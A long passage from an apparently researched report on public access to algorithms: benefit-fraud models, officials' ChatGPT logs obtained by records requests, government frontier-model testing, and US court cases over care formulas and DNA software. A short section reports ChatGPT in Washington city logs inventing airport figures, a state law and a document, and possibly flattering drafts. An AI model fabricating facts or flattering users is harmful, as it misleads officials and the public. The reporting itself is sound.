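The false-alarm share is the same in every row. At a base rate of 2%, the algorithm finds almost 17 times as many wrong claims as random selection would, but at 33.3% it does no better than random selection.

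In Rotterdam, random checks found a broken rule in 21% of cases, and the city's evaluation put the model at 50% better than random selection. This suggests that about 31.5% of flagged people had broken a rule and 68.5% had not, almost the same false-alarm share as in Britain. This is a poor result for a model with 315 inputs. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed one of the city's performance charts for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing".

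The base rate and the algorithm's results must also use the same definition of a wrong claim. In France, 18% of randomly checked files contained an overpayment of at least €600 lasting six months or more, while 7% of the checks triggered by the algorithm ended in a finding of fraud. These figures do not show that the algorithm did worse than chance, because fraud requires intent and most overpayments are honest mistakes.

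For its advances model, the DWP collects the data needed for a proper comparison. It sends caseworkers a random sample of low-scoring claims along with the high-scoring ones, without telling them which are which. The combined results could be used to estimate the base rate and how many wrong claims the model misses. But when someone asked for the model's error rate in December 2024, the department refused to disclose it.

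The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* describes an unemployment fraud system in Michigan that had a 93% error rate and automatically denied benefits to tens of thousands of qualified people. A letter asking for a payslip is a nuisance, but no base rate could justify the harm in Michigan, where some of those people went bankrupt or lost their homes.

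### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

Most of the DWP's full and partial refusals relied on the exemption for law enforcement. The department argued that fraudsters could use the information to game its systems. According to a passage quoted by CGT Finances, a trade union branch, CNAF had given the same reason for withholding its code, arguing that people who knew the criteria could put together fraudulent files to avoid them.

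The concern that disclosure would help fraudsters is reasonable. In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found people sharing advice on social media about how to claim benefit advances fraudulently. Anyone who knew that a particular answer triggered a check could give a different one, and an organised group could do this hundreds of times.

How well people could manipulate their scores depends on the inputs. People in Rotterdam could not make themselves older to get a lower score, and passing a Dutch exam takes effort that the city presumably wants them to make. Many of the French inputs also determine how much a household receives, so lying about them may cost the fraudster money. Other inputs are easier to manipulate. For example, the new French model considers how often and by how much people correct their pre-filled income downwards. Someone who wants to hide earnings now knows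 to keep the corrections small, although this also limits their gain.

Random checks offer limited protection. CNAF randomly checks 6,000 of 13.8 million households a year, or about 1 in 2,300. The agency could discover through these checks that a new kind of fraud was spreading, but it would then have to update its model, which it plans to leave unchanged for several years. Most of its protection comes from comparing declarations with data from employers and other agencies, which a claimant cannot change by knowing the model's weights.

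The argument that disclosure would help fraudsters is also much weaker for some records than for others. A list of inputs and weights could help someone avoid a check. A fairness analysis showing that a model flags disabled people too often would help a fraudster very little, and the department could black out any inputs it mentions. An overall error rate reveals none of the model's criteria, though a very low detection rate might encourage people to attempt fraud.

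The DWP's conduct suggests that it did not always weigh these differences carefully. After completing the February 2024 analysis, it refused two requests for a fairness analysis or equality assessment of the advances model, then gave that analysis to someone else. CNAF went further by publishing the weights of a model in active use, after years of calling this dangerous. Its April 2026 report on fraud prevention (CNAF, 2026) presents the publication as a strength. If fraud does not rise noticeably over the next few years, other agencies will find the gaming argument harder to make. CNAF is well placed to measure this with its random checks, but pre-filled declarations were introduced at the same time, so any change in fraud will be difficult to attribute to the disclosure.

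### Commercial secrecy, cost and appeals

Agencies that rent software from a company often say they cannot disclose the company's trade secrets. Feathers reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, obtained copies of government contracts that required the vendor of a fraud detection product to test whether it worked. When the group asked for the test results, agencies resisted or called them proprietary. The public was paying for these tests, and results can usually be released without revealing the code.

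The DWP also cited commercial interests in refusing requests about its advances model, even though its own staff had built it. The claim may have had some basis, because an outside company, Kainos, built a related system for £3.3 million and redactions hide how the two are connected. Rotterdam disclosed its model even though Accenture had helped build it.

Cost is easier to deal with because requesters can reduce it by asking for less. Currie and Spring found that between 2018 and 2022, requests for named documents succeeded more often than general questions about how the department used AI. A privacy impact assessment is one file, while a request for "all information about algorithms" could require staff to search several teams' records.

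Requesters who appealed a refusal often got documents. One person asked for privacy assessments in February 2022 and was told that finding them would cost too much. After an internal review and a complaint to the Information Commissioner, the department released eight, all heavily redacted, about a year after the request. Three other requesters got documents only after complaining to the Commissioner. People who asked for the same documents and accepted a refusal received none.

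Appeals did not remove all the redactions, and the department could cite an earlier decision by the Commissioner on its right to redact one of these assessments. The department later released a much fuller version of that assessment to another requester, who had also complained. None of the 51 requests produced a model's code or weights.

The French agency CNAF published a live model nearly four years after the first requests, without a court order. The organisations suing CNAF still lacked the 2018 version, which was in use when they went to court. La Quadrature du Net requested that version again on 28 January 2026 and had received no answer by its next filing in February. CNAF had already replaced the 2018 version, so it would have been of little use to fraudsters.

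## Public-records requests about officials' chatbot use and government tests of frontier models

Rotterdam and the French benefits agency held the models that scored people, so outsiders could request the models themselves. When officials use ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps the model and the public body has only the conversations. These are output logs like the ones users donated to researchers, but outsiders can obtain them through a freedom of information request without the user's consent. Some governments also hold results from their own tests of frontier models, along with safety reports that developers must file.

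### A minister's seven questions

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. In January 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* asked his department for his full ChatGPT history, in the format that OpenAI lets users export.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) refused the request. It said in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (DSIT, 2025) that the account mixed personal and official conversations, and that only the official ones counted as information it held. The department added that extracting those from the export's data file would exceed the £600 cost limit, and suggested asking for a plain text copy of Kyle's official prompts and the replies. The magazine narrowed its request to these and received them on 11 March, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and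 podcasts*.

DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, which of those had the most listeners, and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. He also asked for explanations of antimatter, quantum and, twice, digital inclusion. ChatGPT named two programmes in answer to the question about listeners, without choosing between them. It gave ten reasons for small businesses' slow adoption of AI but cited no sources. One of the reasons was a lack of government support, which was partly Kyle's responsibility.

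The release reveals more about Kyle than about ChatGPT. Anyone could have typed the same questions, and nothing in the text shows whether the answers affected policy. It also has no dates or model names, so nobody can attribute the answers to a particular version. The data file that the department had declined to process would normally include both. The department's cost argument is weak here, because once staff had found the seven official exchanges, looking up the date and model of each should have taken minutes.

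### How later British requests fared

Other people soon tried to repeat the magazine's success. On 10 April 2025 DSIT (2025) told one requester that no other minister in the department had used ChatGPT officially. The same day, it refused another person's request for four of those ministers' chatbot conversations, saying that it held relevant information but that the request was vexatious because of the work involved. Both replies could be true, since the second request also covered AI systems other than ChatGPT. But the refusal advised narrowing a part of the request about an email with a particular subject line, and the request had no such part. Staff had probably reused text from a different reply.

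In *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (DSIT, 2025), the department refused a request covering all UK ministers on cost grounds and advised the requester to name a chatbot, a minister and a date range. The Welsh Government's *ATISN 24669* (2025) reports no records of ministers' conversations with ChatGPT since the start of 2024. The Home Office gave a similar answer about its own use of ChatGPT, and the regulator accepted that answer in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2025).

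A reply that no records are held can mean that nobody used a chatbot or that nobody kept the conversations. Thousands of civil servants used Redbox, the government's own chatbot, but departments said they did not retain the prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025).

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has since clarified the rules in guidance announced in May 2026, which is mainly meant to help authorities deal with requests written with AI (ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests*). *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the guidance document, also confirms that the Act covers prompts and replies from officials' work. If a tool saves past conversations, the authority must search it. An authority cannot withhold a reply just because the reply is wrong, which matters to anyone studying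 a model's errors.

A tribunal has limited an agency's ability to keep secret whether it uses language models. In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research, asked the tax authority, HMRC, how it used them to check claims. HMRC first said that it held relevant information but would not release it, then refused to confirm or deny holding any. The Information Commissioner accepted the second response. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) reports that the tribunal overturned the Commissioner's decision, partly because HMRC had no evidence that confirmation would increase fraud. HMRC had 35 working days to say whether it held the information, and then had to release it or cite another exemption.

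### Thousands of pages from Washington state

American requests for chatbot logs began earlier. In April 2023 Rose Terse, in a request titled *ChatGPT chat history*, asked for all ChatGPT sessions that Seattle police employees had held on city devices since March. State law favoured such requests, because a Washington court had ruled in 2015 that even automatic logs of internet access were public records, as Schwabe's *Navigating the Digital Tide* explains. In 2024, Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* advised agencies that prompts and replies about public business are public records too.

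The reporter Nate Sanford asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. His article *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) focuses on Bellingham and Everett, which replied fastest and most fully.

The logs show ChatGPT inventing facts. It made up passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, cited a nonexistent state law to an Everett police officer, and referred an Everett finance official to a document that does not exist. It also misread material staff had supplied. Asked to find the themes in a group of 29 public comments on Everett's development plan, it reported "significant concerns" about rapid growth, but the employee who checked the comments found mostly support for more housing. When the employee corrected it, ChatGPT offered a new analysis.

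Outsiders can check errors like these against public sources. Flattery is harder to establish, because some of the officials' drafts that ChatGPT called "excellent" and "well-crafted" may have been good. A tester would have to submit a bad draft and see whether ChatGPT still praised it.

One set of logs also recorded a change in ChatGPT's behaviour that someone testing it only afterwards would have missed. In his second article, *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025), Sanford describes a Bellingham official who used ChatGPT for months to make dozens of memes about the Minions, the yellow cartoon characters. ChatGPT then began refusing these requests, and also refused one for "humanoid banana memes". Sanford attributes the refusals to an apparent change in content policy.

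Most of the findings were about the users. Sanford compared the logs with letters and emails that the cities had sent, which showed how much of the model's text reached the public. A resident who complained about unploughed snow received a reply written by the model, with four words added by a city employee. About half the sentences in a grant recommendation from Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output. None of the documents Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI. Staff had corrected most of the errors he found in drafts of official documents, so counting the mistakes in the logs would overstate how many reached the public.

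The logs are also incomplete. The two cities released no conversations by elected officials, although Lund said she had used ChatGPT and Claude. She had not been logged in, so she had no saved chats. Records officers blacked out confidential material, such as code for tracking homeless encampments. Some logs end with the employee asking ChatGPT how to export their history, presumably after hearing of the records request. Employees who export their own history could delete embarrassing conversations first, though nothing indicates that any did.

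### From examples to an error rate

Reporters elsewhere copied the request, and some had trouble getting records, according to Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*. The logs showed that officials in Chattanooga, like those in Bellingham, had used AI to help write their city's AI policy. The National Association of Attorneys General's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026) told state agencies to prepare for such requests.

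Pennsylvania agencies resisted when the broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen of them for employees' ChatGPT logs. The governor's office argued that the chats were personal working notes or internal deliberations. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that a February 2026 ruling by the state's open records agency will probably keep many of these conversations secret. The reasoning fits an employee trying out ideas much better than it fits the snow complaint, where the chatbot's reply was nearly the final letter.

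Researchers have now pooled enough logs to measure some behaviours. *GovChat* collected 3,216 conversations from 15 state and local jurisdictions in five states, dating from 2023 to 2026. About 20% concerned policy analysis and 16% contracting. Errors appeared in 19% of the legal citations that the chatbots generated.

The 19% error rate for citations comes from ordinary work, so invented test questions could not have measured it. If errors were independent, a memo with three citations would have a 47% chance of containing at least one bad citation (1 − 0.81³). The real chance is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult questions. The rate combines results from models released over several years, so it does not describe any current model, and it covers only places that released their logs.

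### Government test results in Britain and the United States

Officials' chatbot logs show models doing office work. Government test results are more likely than these logs to contain evidence about dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, mainly through negotiated access.

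Freedom of information law covers both bodies. The British institute is part of DSIT, the department that released Kyle's prompts, and CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Few requests for their test results seem to have become public, so the wording of the exemptions is the best guide to what a requester could get.

In Britain, the exemptions for national security and commercial harm both require a public-interest test. Two other exemptions apply without that test. One covers information that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them. The other covers information that a public body obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence, although a court deciding whether there was a breach does consider the public interest. The confidence exemption fits a developer's confidential safety report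 better than a score that the institute's own staff measured. To withhold the score, the department would probably have to rely on national security or commercial harm, and explain why a summary would be harmful too.

The American act has a similar gap. Its exemption for confidential business information covers information an agency obtained from a person or company outside the federal government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use by dropping the requirement that disclosure cause substantial competitive harm. But the exemption still does not cover a result that CAISI produced itself, unless the result would reveal something the developer had supplied.

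Another statute can close that gap if an agency does the work under a cooperative research and development agreement. The agency may then keep commercially sensitive results secret for up to five years, even if its own staff produced them, and by then the model would be long out of date. The government can also classify results on national security grounds, or withhold drafts and recommendations as internal deliberations. The exemption for deliberations does not normally cover facts that the agency can separate from opinions, so a table of test scores is easier to obtain than a memo about whether the scores are a concern.

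The non-profit Public Citizen requested records of the White House budget office's final actions and completed reviews on the use of the chatbot Grok in federal agencies. Such records could show what officials knew when they approved a model, but they would include safety test results only if somebody had put those in the file.

### Developers' filings in Brussels and California

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also test them and report serious incidents. Article 78 requires the Commission to keep what it obtains confidential and to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the effectiveness of investigations.

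Article 78 applies "in accordance with Union or national law", so it does not settle every request. That law includes Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by the EU's institutions. The Commission has 15 working days to respond and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. A requester can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also protect commercial interests and investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document falls under an exception, the Commission must release the rest.

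How much a requester could get depends largely on whether the Commission may treat the filings as confidential as a group. EU courts allow this for documents from merger investigations, so the Commission doesn't have to justify each redaction. But in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice held that the EU's medicines agency did not have to presume that a clinical study report was confidential. The drug company had to identify the passages whose release would harm it and explain how. A model's safety report is like a clinical study report because both contain tests of a product the public will use. However, the Commission can also use safety reports to investigate developers, so it would probably emphasize their similarity to merger files.

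California's law is much clearer. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, and a report whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents to it, usually within 15 days. The law exempts the assessments and incident reports from the California Public Records Act, with no public-interest balancing test, so even an assessment of a model the company has since retired stays secret.

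From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents, so a reader who saw a total of nine could not tell whether one developer had eight of them. A requester might ask for the office's own emails or procedures, since the exemption names the companies' reports but not every related record. The office could still argue that releasing these records would expose what the reports contain.

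### Secrecy and summaries

Full test records can be dangerous because they may include prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or correct answers to questions about making a weapon. Publishing the questions can also ruin a test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not.

Governments also worry that developers will stop cooperating. This concern is strongest where access is voluntary, since a company that expects its test results to become public can decline the next test. It is weaker in the EU and California, where the law requires developers to file reports, though developers could still make those reports vaguer to avoid publicity.

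A summary avoids much of the danger. Suppose testers send a model 200 requests for help with dangerous biology. The model helps with 12 of them, and after the developer adds a safeguard, it helps with one. A government could publish the two rates, 6% and 0.5%, with the model's version and the test dates, and keep the requests and answers secret. Outsiders could then compare the result with the developer's own claims. A criminal might also use the rates to find which company's model was easiest to misuse, so it would be sensible to publish them after the developer has fixed the problem.

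In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and companies continued to give them access afterwards. But the institutes chose what to publish. To find out how selective they are, a requester could ask each institute for a list of the released models it has tested, with the test dates and whether it published the results. The list would contain no dangerous prompts and few commercial secrets, and it would show how many evaluations remain unpublished.

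## Formulas and source code examined in American court cases

An agency can often keep a formula out of a freedom of information release by calling it a trade secret. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the agency to hand over the formula anyway and restrict who may see it. American lawyers have used such orders to examine systems small enough for an expert to recalculate the results by hand or read the code line by line, and they found serious mistakes in several of them.

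### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho helps adults with developmental disabilities live at home through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Each year an assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into a spreadsheet, which calculates a budget for their care. Around 2011 many budgets suddenly fell by 20% or 30%. In an interview with Stanley (2017), *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho said that when he asked the state how it arrived at the new amounts, officials told him the method was a trade secret.

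Eppink's organisation sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and within weeks the judge ruled that the state could not cut people's care for a secret reason. In March 2012 both sides agreed to a *Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. It required the state to provide seven versions of the spreadsheet, descriptions of its statistical methods, and the data behind the formula with people's identities removed. The public could also request this material.

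The spreadsheet started with a fixed amount and added or subtracted a sum for each answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a plaintiff, K.C., whose calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before the remaining answers. Anyone with the spreadsheet could repeat this arithmetic, but whether $3,190.68 was a sensible deduction depended on the data the state had used to set it.

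Those data were poor. The state had started with 3,512 people's records and thrown out about 1,300 as clearly wrong. Many of the rest had an ID number that matched nobody, or an unbelievable entry such as a $24 million budget for one person. The statistical software could use only 733 records. The court put the loss at 66%, which seems to leave out the 1,300 records already thrown out, and the loss is 79% if they are counted.

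The state replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. That might be true if the missing records were a random selection, but the state's own analyst had found that one region was substantially under-represented after a change in its record-keeping.

Eppink also deposed the officials who ran the programme. He asked each of them how the assessment turned into a dollar figure, and each named a colleague who would know, until they had named one another in a circle. Their answers showed that nobody in charge understood the spreadsheet, which he could not have learned from the spreadsheet alone.

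State employees estimated that the tool gave between 10% and 15% of people too little, but the state had never checked the actual number. It had planned regular tests but stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit, which delayed the repair of faults the lawsuit had uncovered. In March 2016 the court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. It ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a better tool and to test it regularly.

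Eppink estimated that the experts' work cost about $50,000, and the court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for four years of work. *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Idaho Business Review, 2023) reports that the parties were then disputing access to the manual for the replacement assessment. The judge told them to work out with the manual's publisher when people could see it, or to agree on another safeguard, such as independent assessors who had the manual.

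### Arkansas's missing diagnoses

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person received, commonly up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state gave the decision to an algorithm that sorted people into tiers with fixed hours, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2017). The plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, estimates that about 4,000 of the programme's 8,000 recipients faced cuts.

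The organisation first went to federal court for an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. At the trial in October 2016, its lawyer asked Brant Fries, a researcher who had helped develop the algorithm, to work out Jacobs's tier from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation for her.

The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not count diabetes. A separate coding mistake affected people with cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that advocates discovered these problems during the litigation, and that the problems had reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Fries did not accept that leaving out diabetes was an error, since New York used the same version, but he calculated that the omission had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients.

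Both rulings for the plaintiffs concerned notice. The federal court found for Jacobs because the state had not properly told her why it made the cut, but it rejected her claim that the state's standards were too unclear (Marshall, 2016, *Judgment*). In *Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order for the plaintiffs in 2017 because the state had probably failed to announce the algorithm properly when it consulted on the new rules. A lower court then blocked the system for everyone. The state adopted a new rule in October 2018, and the court lifted its order (Womack, 2019, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*).

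Legal Aid's account correctly says that a court threw out Arkansas's algorithm. But the court's test was whether the state had announced the algorithm correctly, so a faulty algorithm would pass if it were properly announced. Arkansas introduced another algorithm in January 2019, according to a later case, *Elder v. Putnam*.

### How an expert finds a coding error

Fries could check Jacobs's result because he knew the rule the software was supposed to follow. An invented care budget shows how this works. Suppose a state's manual contains this rule:

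budget = $24,000 + ($3,000 × toileting) + ($2,500 × feeding) + ($4,000 if the person needs nursing)

The assessor scores toileting and feeding from 0 (independent) to 3 (total support). A programmer copied the line for toileting to make the line for feeding and changed the dollar amount, but forgot to change the name of the score. The feeding line therefore multiplies $2,500 by the toileting score instead of the feeding score.

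An expert who has the manual and four people's files can calculate each budget by hand and compare it with the program's result:

| Person | Toileting | Feeding | Nursing | Budget under the manual | Program's result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | No | $24,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | Yes | $44,500 | $44,500 | $0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | Yes | $38,500 | $33,500 | −$5,000 |
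| D | 2 | 1 | No | $32,500 | $35,000 | +$2,500 |

A programmer would probably first try A, someone with no needs, and B, someone with the greatest needs. Both results are correct, but the results for C and D are wrong. The differences are multiples of $2,500, the amount for feeding, and disappear when the two scores are equal. The expert therefore checks the line for feeding and finds the wrong name in it.

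C would have had little chance on her own. She would know only that her budget was $33,500, and D, who received too much, would have no reason to complain.

### Houston's teacher scores

Teachers in Houston could not do this kind of check. From 2011 to 2015 the school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that estimated a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

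The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas explains that the software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. With a difference of −3 and a standard error of 1.50, a teacher would get exactly −2 and avoid that category. With a standard error of 1.49, the same teacher would get −2.01 and be placed in it.

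A small mistake could therefore matter a great deal, but SAS kept its code and methods from the district as well as the teachers. The district did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a known mistake, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of every teacher, which could change other teachers' scores.

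The judge compared the case to a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had ruled that they were entitled to test the samples themselves. The Houston judge reasoned that teachers likewise needed a way to check the scores that could cost them their jobs. He did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, writing that if an agency makes such decisions with a secret algorithm that does not allow due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

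The ruling let this claim proceed but did not decide it. The judge dismissed the claim that the scores were irrational, partly because one of the teachers' experts had accepted that they correlated with teachers' effect on test results. American School & University reports that the district settled later that year and agreed not to use the method. The teachers won without anyone establishing whether their scores were correct. The Houston argument is therefore useful when a vendor refuses to disclose anything, but it depends on the Constitution, so employees of a private company could not use it.

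### New York's DNA software

Defendants in criminal trials face the same secrecy when the evidence against them comes from software. A DNA sample from a gun may contain traces of several people, and laboratories use a program to judge whether the defendant is one of them. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes how an analyst enters the sample, the defendant's DNA profile and an estimate of the number of contributors. The program then calculates a likelihood ratio:

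likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the defendant contributed ÷ probability of the same results if the defendant did not

A ratio of 100 means the results are 100 times as probable if the defendant contributed to the DNA sample as if the defendant did not. A ratio below 1 favours the defendant. The program calculates a ratio for each of several locations in the DNA and multiplies them together.

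New York City's medical examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 investigations between 2011 and 2017. For over five years the office refused to let defence experts review it, even under a protective order. In 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to give the code to the defence of Kevin Johnson, who faced gun possession charges. Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017) reports that FST had produced ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other.

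The defence experts ran a sample from the medical examiner's validation study, a pen that several people had handled. They got a different ratio from the one in the study and traced the difference to an undisclosed function. People carry different variants of DNA at each location, and the function left out any location where the variants in the sample together made up at least 97% of those in any one of four population groups.

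Leaving out a location has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. For the pen, the three missing ratios should have been 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is about 2.2, so leaving them out more than halved the combined ratio, which favoured the person being compared. If only the 0.53 had been left out, the evidence against that person would have looked almost twice as strong.

The medical examiner had changed the program in spring 2011, soon after starting to use it, without telling the state commission that had approved it based on the validation study. An official later said the change had not affected the program's methodology. A validation study is evidence only about the version the laboratory tested, and readers of this one could not have learned from it that the program had changed.

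Caproni's protective order at first barred the experts from discussing the code. She lifted it in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues could then measure the function's effect. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, they ran FST with and without it on all 439 samples from the validation study, which the defence in another case had obtained on paper and partly transcribed. The function dropped data in 104 of the samples. It also shifted the results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample, although the researchers found no evidence that the office had intended this.

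### Whether testing makes code review unnecessary

Developers of DNA software argue that testing finds errors and reading code seldom does. Buckleton, Bright and colleagues make the most detailed case in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022). They work on STRmix, a program that its creators say laboratories have used in over 690,000 cases. They list 18 errors found in STRmix and two other DNA programs after release, all through testing, use or repeated calculation. They add that rerunning a sample led the experts to the function in FST, and they consider the function's effect small.

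Buckleton and colleagues' best example is EuroForMix, whose code anyone can read. For one mixture of four people's DNA, STRmix produced a ratio of about 10<sup>20</sup> for a person who had contributed, while EuroForMix produced about 0.02, which was evidence against that person having contributed. A coding error in EuroForMix caused the discrepancy. Buckleton and colleagues struggled to see the mistake even after the developer showed them the right part of the code.

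Outsiders have found few errors by reading the code of commercial DNA programs, which is unsurprising because they have rarely been allowed to read it. Testing also requires access to the program, which New York's medical examiner had withheld along with the code. Without the court order, the experts could not have rerun the sample from the pen or found out why the result differed. Buckleton and colleagues accept that reading the code could also have revealed the function, and that it helps to diagnose an error after a test produces a strange result.

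Tests also miss errors that appear only in unusual cases. In 2014 a laboratory in Queensland noticed that STRmix gave slightly different ratios for the same person in two kinds of search. The laboratory had to issue new statements with minor changes in 23 cases. Buckleton and colleagues doubt that code review could have caught this error and think testing would probably have missed it too. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) adds that a program's validity depends on the setting, so a study of good samples from two people is weak evidence of how the program performs on a poor sample from four.

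In *State v. Pickett*, a murder case, a New Jersey appeals court ruled in February 2021 that the defendant's experts could examine the source code of TrueAllele, STRmix's main competitor. They could do so under a protective order, before a judge decided whether the jury could hear the program's results. The court did not find TrueAllele unreliable. Most American courts had refused such requests. The parties in *Pickett* were still litigating when Buckleton and colleagues wrote in 2022.

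TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Its developer argued that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. But a reviewer would not have to read all of it, because a suspicious result can lead them to a small part of the code, as happened with FST.

### Why the method fails for large neural networks

An expert who has a neural network's weights, the exact input and the right software can usually reproduce its output, including any bias or false statement in it. But the expert would have nothing to compare that output with, because no manual states what the weights should be. Recalculating the invented care budget revealed a mistake only because the manual stated what the answer should be.

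Reading the code does not help much either, because the same short program could run a model that gives sound medical advice or one that invents it. The difference is in the weights, and reading 100 billion of them at one per second would take more than 3,000 years and reveal almost nothing. Researchers can identify some patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts, but they are far from fully explaining why it gave a particular answer.

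Code review can still find mistakes in the code around a network. For example, a hiring tool might cut off every CV after two pages, or put graduation dates in the field for work experience. To study what the network itself has learned, experts have to change inputs one at a time, as the reporters did with Rotterdam's model, or compare large numbers of real results.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit over AI screening of job applicants will probably depend on such comparisons. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through recruitment software that Workday sells to employers, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

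Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let much of the case proceed because employers might have delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make it their agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to cover other applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had screened since September 2020.

In July 2025 Lin ruled that this group included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its AI features. The list helps identify applicants who may join the case, but it does not show how the product ranks people or whether older applicants do worse.

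The parties disagree about whether Workday's tools amount to one system that a court can judge as a whole. Workday says its customers set the criteria and make the hiring decisions. Lin's ruling in May allows Workday to challenge the group again after discovery.

The disagreement also affects the statistics. Suppose a warehouse passes 60% of its applicants and a software company passes 20%, with no difference between age groups at either. If 80% of younger people and 40% of older people apply to the warehouse, and the rest apply to the software company, 52% of younger applicants pass overall and 36% of older ones do. The gap comes entirely from where people applied. Combined figures can also hide a disadvantage that one employer's settings create for older applicants.

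Mobley's experts would therefore need scores, ages and settings for each employer separately, and the version of the tool in use. Workday may not have all of this. The employers are not defendants, so his lawyers might have to subpoena each of them.

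## The ChatGPT conversation logs in The New York Times v. OpenAI

In the New York copyright case, OpenAI alone held the records, whereas Mobley's lawyers may have to collect hiring records from one employer after another. The court made OpenAI hand over millions of ChatGPT conversations. Experts for both sides then searched them for copied news articles and counted what they found.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build the models behind ChatGPT. The owners of the *Chicago Tribune* and seven other newspapers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, *The Intercept* and the media company Ziff Davis brought similar cases. Judge Sidney Stein now hears the cases together, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence.

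OpenAI's main defence is fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copy harms the market for the original. The publishers therefore wanted the training data, to show which articles OpenAI had copied, and the output logs, to show how often ChatGPT reproduced them word for word for users, which is known as regurgitation.

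### Searching the training data in a locked room

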